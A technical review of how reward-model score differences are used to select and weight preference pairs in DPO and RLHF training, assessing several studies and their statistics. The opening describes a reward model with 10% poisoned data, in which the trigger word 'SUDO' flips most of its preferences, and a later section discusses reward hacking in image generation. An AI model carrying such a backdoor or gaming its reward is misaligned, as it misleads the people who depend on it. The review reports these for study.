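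The study also includes a reward model whose makers poisoned 10% of its training examples. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt flipped 92.5% of its correct preferences on the harmlessness pairs. Ordinary rewording would not reveal this hidden trigger, so it also matters where a downloaded reward model comes from.

For images, Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, define sharpness as a number:

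sharpness = average of [ r(x) − lowest r(x + ε) with ‖ε‖ < ρ ]

x is a generated image, ε a small change to its pixels and ρ the largest change allowed. The formula measures how far the score can fall in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. In practice they take one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

Kim and Sim fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to maximise one reward model's score. During training, they tracked the reward's sharpness and the scores from two other models, which served as proxies for human preference. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with one of these scores and −0.67 with the other. Kim and Sim connect this to reward hacking, in which the score rises without a matching improvement in quality, because a sharp reward lets the generator gain score through tiny changes that people would not value. However, the correlations come from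 following training over time, and two quantities that both drift during a run can correlate even if neither causes the other.

Kim and Sim's remedy gives better evidence. Before computing each update, they shift both the image and the generator's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, so training favours images whose neighbours also score well. With one existing fine-tuning method, this raised the target score from 24.9 to 32.0 on a standard set of prompts and improved both other scores. They also ran a human comparison, but treat it only as supporting evidence because it had just 17 annotators.

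None of this transfers directly to weighting text pairs, because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and because the remedy needs gradients through the reward model, whereas d is fixed before DPO starts. The definition does suggest testing text by rewording both responses several times in ordinary ways, scoring every version, and measuring how much d changes. Multiplying all scores by 3 would triple Kim and Sim's sharpness, so a comparison between two reward models should first divide each model's change in d by its typical size of d. If a pair's d ranges from 2 to 12 across equivalent wordings, there is little support for giving the pair a weight of 12.

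### Disagreement between reward models

Another check is to train several reward models on the same data, which shows how much of a score depends on chance. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten from a 2-billion-parameter language model on about 50,000 preference pairs and had all ten score the same responses. The variance across models ranged from 3 to 14 depending on the response (the caption to their histograms puts the maximum nearer 10), and its mean was above 4 on each of four test sets. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a score difference of 2 between two responses corresponds to 88% agreement on which is better, compared with 50% for no difference.

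These figures are for the scores of single responses, but the weights depend on the difference between two scores. If the ten models' scores differed only by a constant for each model, the variance could be large even though d was the same for all ten. Banerjee and colleagues found that the differences also varied substantially between models, though they show this only in histograms. If the errors on the two responses were independent, a variance of 4 for each would give d a standard deviation of 2.8.

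The ten models were also not fully independent, because they shared one frozen network and differed only in the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score. Each final layer started from different random values and trained for half an epoch. Ten separate networks might disagree more, because their internal representations would differ too. But some of the measured disagreement may be left over from the random starting values, and longer training would have reduced that part. The experiment shows that disagreement can be large, but the amount measured here will not carry over to another reward model.

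Banerjee and colleagues then used the disagreement in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Ordinary PPO charges the language model for moving away from the reference model at the same rate everywhere. Their version multiplies the charge by the variance of the reward:

maximise: average of [ reward − β × variance × log(π/π_ref) ]

The language model can then move freely towards responses on which the reward models agree, and is penalised more for moving towards responses on which they disagree. In the experiment, 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, were trained with each method, with β set so that both methods ended at a similar distance from the reference model. A larger reward model served as the "true" reward. With ordinary PPO, 29% of the copies ended up worse than the reference model. With the variance-aware version,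 5% did, and the average reward was not significantly different (0.34 against 0.31).

Banerjee and colleagues repeated the comparison with two larger language models and three prompted models as judges, and the risk fell in all six combinations. Three of the drops were large, such as 36% to 7%, and the other three were between five and seven percentage points. They report the smaller drops as significant, with p-values of 0.03 to 0.04, but a standard test on two groups of 80 gives about 0.2. The noise here was also artificial. Each judge gave a range for a text's aesthetic value, training drew a random number from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true value.

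An earlier version of the work found a larger loss of reward. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained 40 copies of GPT-2 with each method on short continuations of film reviews. The reference model scored 0.19, ordinary PPO averaged 0.34 and the variance-aware method averaged 0.22. The variance-aware method made the outcome more predictable, cutting the variance between copies from 0.06 to 0.012, but gave up four fifths of PPO's improvement. The two versions of the work used different prompts and response lengths, so it remains unclear when the added safety reduces reward.

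The method helps only if uncertainty varies between responses. If the variance were the same everywhere, multiplying by it would have the same effect as changing β. In a further test, narrowing the judges' scale from 1–100 to 1–10 made the uncertainties more alike, and the method then reduced variance between runs by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.5.

For preference pairs, the natural counterpart is to compute d with several reward models and give less weight to pairs on which they disagree. Neither paper tests this. It also can't detect mistakes that all the models share, and models trained on the same labels will share many.

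### An order for the checks

1. Score held-out pairs that have human labels, and read the pairs with the largest differences in either direction. If the labels look wrong, fix them before fitting anything.
2. Draw a histogram of d for the training pairs. Look for a long tail or two separate clusters. A very narrow spread is also a warning, because it may leave too little signal to tell responses apart.
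3. Make a calibration plot for each major kind of prompt, fit T, and divide the differences by it.
4. Reword a few hundred pairs, including the ones with the largest d, and score them again. Keep a large weight only where d stays large.
5. Score the same pairs with a second, calibrated reward model, preferably one that learned from different labels. Where the two disagree about the sign of d, inspect the pair or leave it out.
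6. Compute the weights and the effective number of pairs per batch. If most of the weight sits on pairs that failed step 4 or 5, start with equal weights.

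## Choosing pairs by the size of their reward difference

The simplest use of a reward difference is to decide which pairs to train on. The label is more trustworthy when d is large, because fewer judges would disagree with it. But a pair with a very large d may teach the model only what it already knows, and the outliers are also among these pairs. Pairs with a small d are often mislabelled, but they are the ones that distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

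Published experiments variously favour large differences, moderate ones and a wide mixture. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things under similar names.

### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts instead of individual pairs. They sample several responses to a prompt and use the reward model to predict the probability p = σ(d) that a judge would prefer one response to another. Preference variance (PVar) is the variance of p over all the pairs of responses:

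PVar = average of (p − ½)²

The mean of p is ½ because the average includes each pair in both orders. PVar is 0 when all the responses have the same score, and it can't exceed 0.25.

This ceiling limits the influence of outliers. Suppose five responses to one prompt score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 12, and five responses to another score 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The first prompt has the larger gap between its best and worst scores, but its PVar is 0.10, compared with 0.20 for the second. PVar still depends on the score scale. If every d for a prompt is 1 or −1, PVar is 0.05, and tripling the scores raises it to 0.20.

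To test PVar, Guo and colleagues ranked prompts by it and trained two models with DPO on the top half, the bottom half or a random half. Each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. The table gives win rates on two benchmarks in which GPT-4-Turbo compares the model's answers with reference answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general instructions, and its win rates here are corrected for answer length. Arena-Hard has harder prompts.

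| Model and prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0: top / random / bottom | Arena-Hard: top / random / bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 / 34.9 / 34.8 | 32.2 / 31.0 / 30.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 / 33.6 / 32.9 | 30.0 / 28.8 / 29.2 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 / 31.0 / 30.1 | 19.6 / 17.7 / 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 / 29.1 / 28.2 | 20.4 / 18.0 / 16.7 |

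The top half wins every comparison, by 0.2 to 3.4 points over the random half. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so few of these gaps mean much alone, but the consistent direction is reasonable evidence of a small benefit. The top half also came out ahead on both of these measures at β = 0.01 instead of 0.1. (Three of the Arena-Hard figures there are identical to those at β = 0.1, which looks like a copying error.)

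PVar also did better than choosing the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. Across two further datasets and three reward models, its advantage was 1.0 to 2.0 points in raw win rate and 0.4 to 2.1 after the length correction. In Guo and colleagues' results, the advantage is usually largest with the middle-sized reward model, although they say it widens with the smallest and least reliable one.

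Their most striking result came from training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the dataset's own labels, which gave 34.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 30.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 32.5% and 28.8% for the full dataset. They call these labels human, but GPT-4 produced them. More importantly, they did not train on a random 10% for comparison. The full run made about ten times as many updates, so the smaller run may have done better partly because it stopped earlier.

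### What the gradient bound proves

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer high-variance prompts, an upper limit on the size of a prompt's DPO gradient:

‖gradient‖ ≤ 8βLγ × PVar^(1/3)

L is the maximum response length, and γ limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its parameters. PVar here uses the model's own implicit rewards and current responses. The proof splits the response pairs by how far p is from ½. Pairs with p close to ½ nearly cancel because each appears in both orders, which push in opposite directions. Pairs with p far from ½ can have a large effect, but they must be rare if PVar is small.

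The upper bound only limits how large a gradient can be, so a prompt with high PVar may still have a tiny gradient. The bound is also loose, since cutting PVar to an eighth only halves the bound. A large gradient also isn't always useful, for example when it comes from a mislabelled outlier.

The bound has a more basic problem when applied to labelled pairs. At the start of DPO the model equals the reference model, so p is ½ for every pair, PVar is 0, and the bound implies a gradient of zero. But the first DPO step has a coefficient of β/2 on every pair, and the model does learn from it. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that both responses are sampled from the model, with no label to decide which one is chosen. With labels, the gradients from the two orders of a pair no longer cancel.

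A second theorem replaces the model's own PVar with the one computed from an outside reward model and adds an error term. That term includes twice the largest difference, over all responses, between the implicit reward and the reward model's score. Implicit rewards all start at 0, so one response with a score of 5 adds 10 to a sum in which PVar contributes at most 0.25. The support for using PVar therefore comes from the benchmark results.

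### Low reward variance in policy-gradient training

The theory is stronger for RLHF, where the model learns from the scores directly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies policy-gradient methods, which sample responses and raise the probability of those that score above average. If the likely responses to a prompt score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the reward model may have ranked them perfectly, but none scores far enough above average for training to raise its probability much.

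They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the score over the model's own responses to a prompt, which equals half the average squared reward difference between two of them. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The result holds however accurately the reward model ranks responses, and it applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof shows that low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient can't grow quickly. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong.

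In their experiments, one reward model stood in for the true reward. They compressed its scores, which kept the ranking of responses but reduced the separation between them, and used the result to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model. This compressed reward had a variance of 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than learned reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63, even though those models ranked only 59% to 66% of the trained model's own response pairs correctly. Across the seven rewards tested, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, though seven points is a small sample. High variance was also not enough by itself. In a later test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own score the most but did not give the highest true reward, because it was inaccurate.

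This does not carry over directly to choosing pairs for DPO. Dividing every score by 100 would slow policy-gradient training badly but leave a plain DPO run unchanged, because DPO uses the scores only to decide which response is the chosen one. Low variance could still matter in DPO because responses with nearly equal scores are often nearly the same text, and the log-probability gradients of such similar responses largely cancel.

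### Mixing large and small margins in each batch

*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) filters out doubtful pairs and then arranges the rest so that each batch contains a wide range of margins. The margin here is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), which differs from both d and h because it uses neither a reward model nor a reference model.

The filter needs a trial run on the full dataset. It removes a pair if the margin was negative before the trial and even lower afterwards, which suggests that the rest of the data contradicts the label. It then thins out pairs whose margin m is still close to zero after the trial, keeping each with probability

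½ × [1 − tanh((|m| − τ)/γ)]

where τ sets the threshold and γ (unrelated to the γ in the gradient bound) sets how sharp it is. As printed, this formula does the opposite of what they describe, keeping the small margins and discarding the large ones. The minus sign in front of tanh should probably be a plus. In the main experiments τ is 14 and the filter removes 6% of the pairs, which fits the description, because the margins in that dataset have a standard deviation of about 140 and the printed formula would discard most of them.

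The batching method sorts the pairs by margin, assigns them to batches in turn, and then swaps pairs between batches whenever this increases the total variance within batches. The experiments compared these batches with random batches and with batches of nearly identical margins. Win rates are measured against the model before preference training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Similar margins | Random batches | Diverse margins |
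|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.7 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 56.7 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.7 | 55.8 | 59.7 |

Diverse batches perform best throughout, but the gains are oddly out of proportion to the increases in variance. Switching from batches with similar margins to random batches multiplied the variance within batches by 30 to 40 and gained about one point or less on three of the four models. Switching from random to diverse batches added only 7% to 8% to the variance and gained 2 to 4 points. A random batch of m pairs already contains, on average, a share (m − 1)/m of the dataset's variance, so rearranging the pairs can add at most 14% for batches of eight.

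A better explanation may be that the batches become more alike. The total variance of the dataset is fixed, so when the rearrangement increases the variance within batches, it reduces the variance between them. The average margin then hardly changes from one batch to the next, which should make updates more consistent. Some of the gain may also be due to chance, since each uncorrected win rate has an uncertainty of about 1.8 points.

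Filtering alone added 2.1 to 3.7 points when batches were random but only 0.04 to 1.6 points when they were diverse. Ru and colleagues varied the amount of filtering on only one model, which performed best when they removed 10% of the pairs. β-DPO also filters pairs by margin, but it removes those whose margins are far from the average.

### Avoiding the worst response

Training data built from sampled responses usually pair the best response with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* shows that this works less well when the number of samples is large. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

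The remedy starts from the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the scores for each prompt. The main experiment picks out seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD on either side of it. These can form 21 kinds of pair, and the study trained a separate model on each kind, for four starting models. A smaller follow-up with 400 samples per prompt gave these win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

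| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| 2 SD above mean | 28.4 | n/a |

The study recommends a rejected response 2 SD below the mean, but in the table anything from there up to the mean works fairly well, with no clear best point. The two bad choices are the very worst response and one almost as good as the chosen response.

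Training on best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds of pair whose loss the study tracked, but it did not give the best model. The DPO loss measures how well the model separates the pairs it trains on. If the worst of several hundred responses is garbled or off-topic, the model can separate it from the best one by learning to avoid an obvious fault. The loss then falls and the pair soon contributes almost nothing to the updates, so the model learns little about the difference between an ordinary answer and a good one, which is what the benchmark tests.

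The study instead puts the reward model's scores into the loss and argues that −log σ(d) saturates as more samples push the best and worst scores apart. But plain DPO doesn't use those scores in its loss. The size of d is also an unlikely cause. If scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of 400 are about 6 SD apart on average, and choosing a rejected response 2 SD below the mean instead reduces this only to about 5 SD, which is a small change for a gain of seven points. The content of the worst responses probably matters more, although the study doesn't report reading them.

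For practical use, the study takes the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all the samples as the chosen one. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average 1.2 SD below the mean rather than 2, but still on the plateau. With this method, performance mostly improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200.

### Filtering by preference difference

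Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, work with pairs that already have labels. Their Preference Difference is |d|. They keep the pairs with the highest values, aiming for a high mean and a low variance across the dataset.

Their argument is about the noise in a single label. If a share p of judges would prefer the chosen response, and d is the reward difference, then the loss averaged over many judges differs from the loss with one label by (1 − p)d. They average the square of this gap over pairs and split it into two factors, one of which is Var(p) + (1 − mean p)². That factor falls as p gets higher and varies less across pairs.

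The split requires p and d to be independent, but the paper estimates p as σ(d). With that estimate, the gap is 0 at d = 0, peaks at 0.28 near d = 1.3 and falls to 0.03 at d = 5. By this measure, pairs with no reward difference would be ideal, so the derivation gives no reason to drop them. The argument works better once a model has memorised noisy labels. If judges are evenly divided on a pair but the trained model gives it d = 4, the gap is 2.

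The experiments are more persuasive. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, 12 times each. Its judgments matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest |d|, but less than 50% of the time in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest |d| were also less than 50% accurate.

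A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with DPO on the top 60% of pairs had a win rate of 73.6% against the dataset's chosen responses, compared with 66.8% when trained on all the data and 62.2% when trained on the best random subset. Lin and colleagues picked the best proportion for each method after seeing the test results, which somewhat overstates the filter's benefit.

The filter removes only pairs with small differences. For the reward model based on Llama 2, keeping the top 60% raised the mean |d| from 1.28 to 1.89 and lowered its variance from 1.13 to 0.93, but kept every outlier. Taking the absolute value also removes the warning that a negative d provides, since a pair with d = −12 ranks as high as one with d = 12.

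### Three kinds of variation

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate three quantities.

| Quantity | What to compare | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within a prompt | Scores of several responses to one prompt | The model produces both better and worse answers, so there is something to learn |
| Spread across pairs | d for different pairs in the dataset | Some pairs are much clearer than others, and weighting by d will be uneven |
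| Score noise | d for one pair under rewording or another reward model | The reward difference is unreliable |

PVar and reward variance measure the spread within a prompt. Lin and colleagues reduce the spread across pairs, while Ru and colleagues mostly keep it but distribute it evenly over the batches. Choosing prompts with varied responses is therefore compatible with dropping pairs with unclear labels.

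The results on best-against-worst pairs are also compatible. Guo and colleagues estimated PVar from five responses per prompt, and the worst of so few is seldom extreme. *Finding the Sweet Spot* found the damage with 60 or more samples.

Score noise is harder to deal with because it increases the other two. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally good, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, about the disagreement Banerjee and colleagues measured between reward models. The expected PVar is then 0.13, more than half of its maximum, so the prompt looks informative even though there is nothing to learn from it. Selecting prompts for variation without checking the noise will include some like this.

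### Setting the cut-offs

The published filters differ too much for any one of them to serve as a default. Ru and colleagues got their best results after removing about a tenth of their pairs, and Lin and colleagues after removing 40% to 60%. The following procedure finds cut-offs for a particular dataset.

1. On the histogram of d, with the score scale corrected and the signs kept, note the values that mark off the lowest and highest 1% and 5%. If there are several responses per prompt, plot PVar separately.
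2. Take 50 pairs at random from each tail and 50 from around zero. Hide the labels and scores, shuffle the order of the two responses, and have someone choose the better one. Fifty pairs give only a rough estimate: if the reader disagrees with five labels, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.
3. In the negative tail, find out whether the label or the reward model is wrong. Correct the label where possible, and otherwise drop the pair.
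4. In the positive tail, look at why the rejected response scored so low. If it is usually broken or off-topic, pair the chosen response with a more ordinary one, such as the worst of five samples. If the differences are real, a large d alone is no reason to remove the pair.
5. Near zero, raise the lower cut-off until the reader agrees with the labels clearly more often than chance. Giving these pairs less weight is an alternative to dropping them.
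6. Check which kinds of prompt the cut-offs remove. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a question about hacking a computer has high PVar because responses range from refusal to compliance, while "Are you an AI assistant?" has low PVar. Selecting on PVar alone could fill a dataset with questions of the first kind. Lin and colleagues avoided a similar shift by keeping the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs fixed.
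7. Train once on the selected pairs and once on a random subset of the same size, with the same number of updates. Compare them on validation prompts, and keep the final test set out of the choice of cut-off.

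## Weighting each pair's loss by its reward difference

A cut-off gives every pair a weight of 0 or 1. Multiplying each pair's loss by a weight w is more flexible, because a doubtful pair can stay in the dataset with less influence. But researchers disagree about whether w should rise or fall with the reward difference. Some would raise it because they consider large differences reliable and important, while others would lower it because they think the model learns little from obvious pairs.

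### More weight to large differences

Reward Difference Optimization, a 2024 method from Wang and colleagues, weights each pair's preference loss by d^α and leaves any regularisation term unweighted. The exponent α controls how much the weights differ. A pair with d = 12 gets 12 times the weight of a pair with d = 1 when α = 1, and 3.5 times when α = 0.5. In the earlier batch of 64, where four pairs have d = 12 and the rest have d = 1, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the outliers' share of the weight from 44% to 19%.

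They added these weights to DPO and to RRHF, an older method. RRHF penalises the model only when it gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, and it also trains the model to imitate good responses. They used 7-billion-parameter models with HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. Three language models then voted on responses to 300 test prompts from each dataset.

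| Method | Dataset | Weighted version wins | Unweighted version wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 16.3% | 4.7% |
| RRHF | TL;DR | 47.7% | 38.0% | 14.3% |
| DPO | HH-RLHF | 41.7% | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| DPO | TL;DR | 49.7% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Only RRHF on HH-RLHF shows a clear gain. The leads for DPO are 4 and 7 points, each with a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain both. With DPO on HH-RLHF, α = 0.5 and α = 1 also gave almost identical reward-model scores.

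The RRHF run on HH-RLHF used six responses per prompt, ranked by a reward model. That makes 15 pairs per prompt, and many are probably near ties whose order means little. Weighting by d almost removes those pairs, which may be why it helped so much there. However, the coefficient multiplies only the ranking part of the RRHF loss, so it also changes the balance between ranking and imitation. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this change from the effect of down-weighting near ties.

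Better evidence for giving small differences less weight comes from another part of the same work. Wang and colleagues trained a "difference model", which reads both responses together and predicts d directly. It agreed with 71.5% of the human labels on held-out pairs, compared with 67.5% for an ordinary reward model with the same training. Its accuracy rose steadily with the size of its prediction:

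| Size of predicted d | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | 62.6% |
| 1 to 2 | 71.7% |
| 2 to 3 | 85.3% |
| 3 or more | 97.7% |

A pair with d = 3 is clearly more trustworthy than one with d = 0.5. A pair with d = 12 can be only slightly more trustworthy than one with d = 3, because the accuracy in the table is already close to its ceiling at d = 3. A linear weight would still count the d = 12 pair four times as much.

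The formula also fails when d is negative. This happened on more than a quarter of the held-out pairs, where the difference model disagreed with the label. With α = 0.5 the weight is then undefined, and with α = 1 it is negative. A negative weight turns the loss into |d| log σ(βh), which falls without limit as h decreases, so training pushes the chosen response down with a gradient that never fades. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they handled these pairs. Anyone using the method needs a rule for them, such as setting their weight to zero until someone has checked the label.

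### Exact rewards and the policy gradient

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* gives a different argument for large weights. Its models plan routes and pack knapsacks, so the reward of every solution can be calculated exactly. The table gives the figures for its two-pair example, which uses a coefficient of 0.05 in place of β and no reference model. The push on a pair is w times one minus the predicted probability.

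| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward difference | 10 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability of better solution minus that of worse one | 0.01 | −50 |
| Predicted probability of the correct order | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Push with w = 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Push with w = d | 5.0 | 0.009 |

Linear weights correct the bias towards pair B but go too far, pushing about 540 times as hard on pair A. The paper's method, RWPO, uses a milder weight:

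w = 1 + λ × d / (average d in the batch)

The experiments set λ to 0.5 or 1. If the batch contained only these two pairs and λ were 0.5, the weights would be about 2 and 1, and the pushes would be 1.0 and 0.92. The constant 1 ensures that near ties still contribute to training, and dividing by the average keeps the scale of the scores from affecting the weights.

The paper also links reward weighting to the policy gradient, the direction that raises the model's expected reward fastest. One can write this gradient as an average over pairs of the model's own samples, with each pair weighted by its reward difference. At the start of DPO, σ(−βh) is 0.5 for every pair. So if the reference model generated the pairs and the reward model labelled them, setting w = d makes the first step follow the policy gradient on average. This is the strongest theoretical reason for linear weights, but it weakens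 once the margins differ and doesn't apply to pairs generated by another model. It also assumes that d is correct, which is true for a knapsack problem but often false for a chatbot's answer.

In the orienteering problem, the model chooses which stops to visit within a travel limit. On instances with 100 stops, weighted and unweighted training gave nearly the same results. When the models were tested on 500 stops without further training, the unweighted one fell 56% behind a conventional solver and the weighted one only 8%. On a stochastic routing problem of the same size, however, both fell about 27% behind. The weighted version in these tests also had an extra loss term that limits overconfidence, so the results don't show how much the weights contributed.

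In the training curves, weighted training without the extra term also had a smoother average reward than unweighted training, though not as smooth as with the term. So reward weights don't always make training less stable, at least when the rewards are exact and every weight includes a constant baseline.

### Exponential weights

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, weight single responses instead of pairs. They start from the ideal model π* that solves the RLHF objective and train the language model to imitate it. Since they can't sample from π*, they sample from the reference model and correct for the difference by multiplying each response's loss by

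w = π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The weights of two responses to the same prompt therefore differ by a factor of exp(d/β). For d = 1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Exponential weights are always positive, so they avoid the runaway loss that a negative weight causes.

The factor exp(d/β) corrects for sampling imitation data from the wrong model. DPO has no such error, so this derivation doesn't justify weighting a DPO pair's loss by that factor. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ideal solution of the unweighted DPO loss is already π*.

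Du and colleagues also have to estimate Z(x), which they do for each prompt by averaging exp(r/β) × π_ref over the responses in the batch. Most of those responses answer other prompts, so they usually have a tiny probability given this prompt. If π_ref is the probability of the whole response, as the printed formula implies, the prompt's own response will dominate the average. The factor exp(r/β) then almost cancels, and the weight depends mainly on how unlikely the response was. It is therefore unclear how closely the weights followed an exponential function of the reward in practice.

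In the reported results, Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 68.4 with the method and 57.4 with DPO across four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. The DPO baseline looks weak, because the model scored 61.8 before any of this training. Du and colleagues ran DPO at five times the learning rate used by Wang and colleagues and for twice as many epochs, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap. On conversational benchmarks, DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2.0 (8.7% against 8.3%, corrected for length) but behind on Arena-Hard (8.6% against 10.8%).

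### Less weight to large differences

Rho takes the opposite approach in Margin-Adaptive DPO (MADPO). It first computes a coefficient c from the size of d:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / (1 + K exp(λ(|d| − τ))), with K = (c_max − 1)/(1 − c_min)

It then turns c into a weight:

w = σ(c·d)/σ(d) if d > −τ, and w = 1 otherwise

The threshold τ separates hard pairs from easy ones, and the constant K makes c equal 1 when |d| = τ. For pairs with a small difference, c approaches c_max, which must be above 1. For pairs with a large difference, it approaches c_min, which is at least 0 and below 1. The parameter λ, unrelated to the one in RWPO, sets how abruptly c changes around the threshold. The model is meant to learn a margin of c·d, which exaggerates subtle preferences and plays down obvious ones.

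The table uses c_max = 4 and τ = 7, as in Rho's stress test, with c_min = 0.5 and λ = 2 added for illustration.

| d | c | Weight without the cap | Weight with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 3.9 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| −8 | 0.58 | 29 | 1 |
| −12 | 0.50 | 402 | 1 |

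For positive d, the weights hardly vary, because both sigmoids lie between 0.5 and 1 and their ratio stays between 0.5 and 2 whatever the parameters. The large changes all occur at negative d, where the reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. MADPO gives a pair almost no weight when d is moderately negative but full weight when d is extremely negative, which is odd if an extremely negative d suggests a wrong label.

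The uncapped weights can become very large because σ(z) is close to e^z for very negative z, which makes the ratio close to e^((c−1)d). With c = 0.5 and d = −12, that is e^6, or about 400. In a batch with 63 other pairs of weight 1, this pair would have 86% of the total weight.

Rho's stress test on Qwen2.5-7B puts many pairs in this region, because the 30% of pairs with inverted labels all had d above 7 before the inversion. The cap gives these pairs a weight of 1, as DPO does, so the formula predicts that the capped run's gradient norms will stay close to those of plain DPO, and they did. The test tracks only the gradient norm, and stable gradients don't mean that the model learned the right preferences, because it still learns from all the inverted labels at full strength.

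### Which pairs produced the gain

Rho's main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs from TL;DR. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. It judged each comparison twice, with the order of the summaries swapped, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. The net win rate is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. The ranges cover five sampling temperatures, which control how random the generated text is.

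| MADPO compared with | Net win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| IPO | +64.8 to +68.0 |
| DPO | +30.9 to +35.0 |
| β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch | +2.2 to +11.3 |

The standard error is at most about 3 points, so the lead over DPO is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the smallest lead over β-DPO.

An ablation compared each half of the method with the model before preference training. Weighting only the pairs with |d| below τ gave a net win rate of 80.0% to 83.0%, and weighting only the other pairs gave 48.3% to 52.4%. Plain DPO reached 42.0% to 44.9%. The full method roughly tied with the small-difference version, except at temperature 0, where it led by 5.2 points. Rho concludes that amplifying subtle preferences accounts for most of the gain.

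Another possible explanation is that the small-difference version filters out disputed labels, since its formula gives almost no weight to pairs with d between −τ and 0. A further test by Rho fits this explanation. Raising c_max from 2 to 6 improved the net win rate from 39.0% to 58.7%. That change raises the weight of a pair with d = 1 only from 1.20 to 1.36, but cuts the weight of a pair with d = −1 from 0.44 to 0.009. Rho doesn't report how many training pairs had a negative d, so the size of the filtering effect is unknown. Training plain DPO without those pairs would be a simple way to test this explanation.

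If filtering does explain much of the gain, the two weighting policies disagree less than they seem to, because both give doubtful labels less weight. Wang and colleagues do so when d is small, and Rho does so when d is moderately negative. The policies still differ on clear, correctly labelled pairs, where linear weights vary widely and MADPO's barely vary.

The result needs replication because it comes from a single author, one dataset, one model family and one model judge. Rho cautions that it may not carry over to other models or tasks. Results also depend heavily on settings. The c_max test, which fixed β at 0.1, stayed well below the 80% reached in the ablation, for which Rho had tuned β.

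### The margin a weighted loss aims for

DPO sets no finite target for βh on a pair that appears once, with one label, and a positive weight changes only how fast βh grows. If no other pair interferes, a pair with weight 2 follows the same path as a pair with weight 1, twice as fast. Once the model ranks the pair confidently, βh grows roughly with the logarithm of weight times training steps, so a weight of 12 eventually adds only about log 12, or 2.5, more to βh than a weight of 1 would.

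Wang and colleagues similarly argue that their coefficient affects the speed of learning but not the optimal solution. Their derivation treats the coefficient as a constant, although it differs between pairs. In a real network, the pairs also share parameters and training stops long before any margin becomes infinite, so changing the speed of learning changes the final model.

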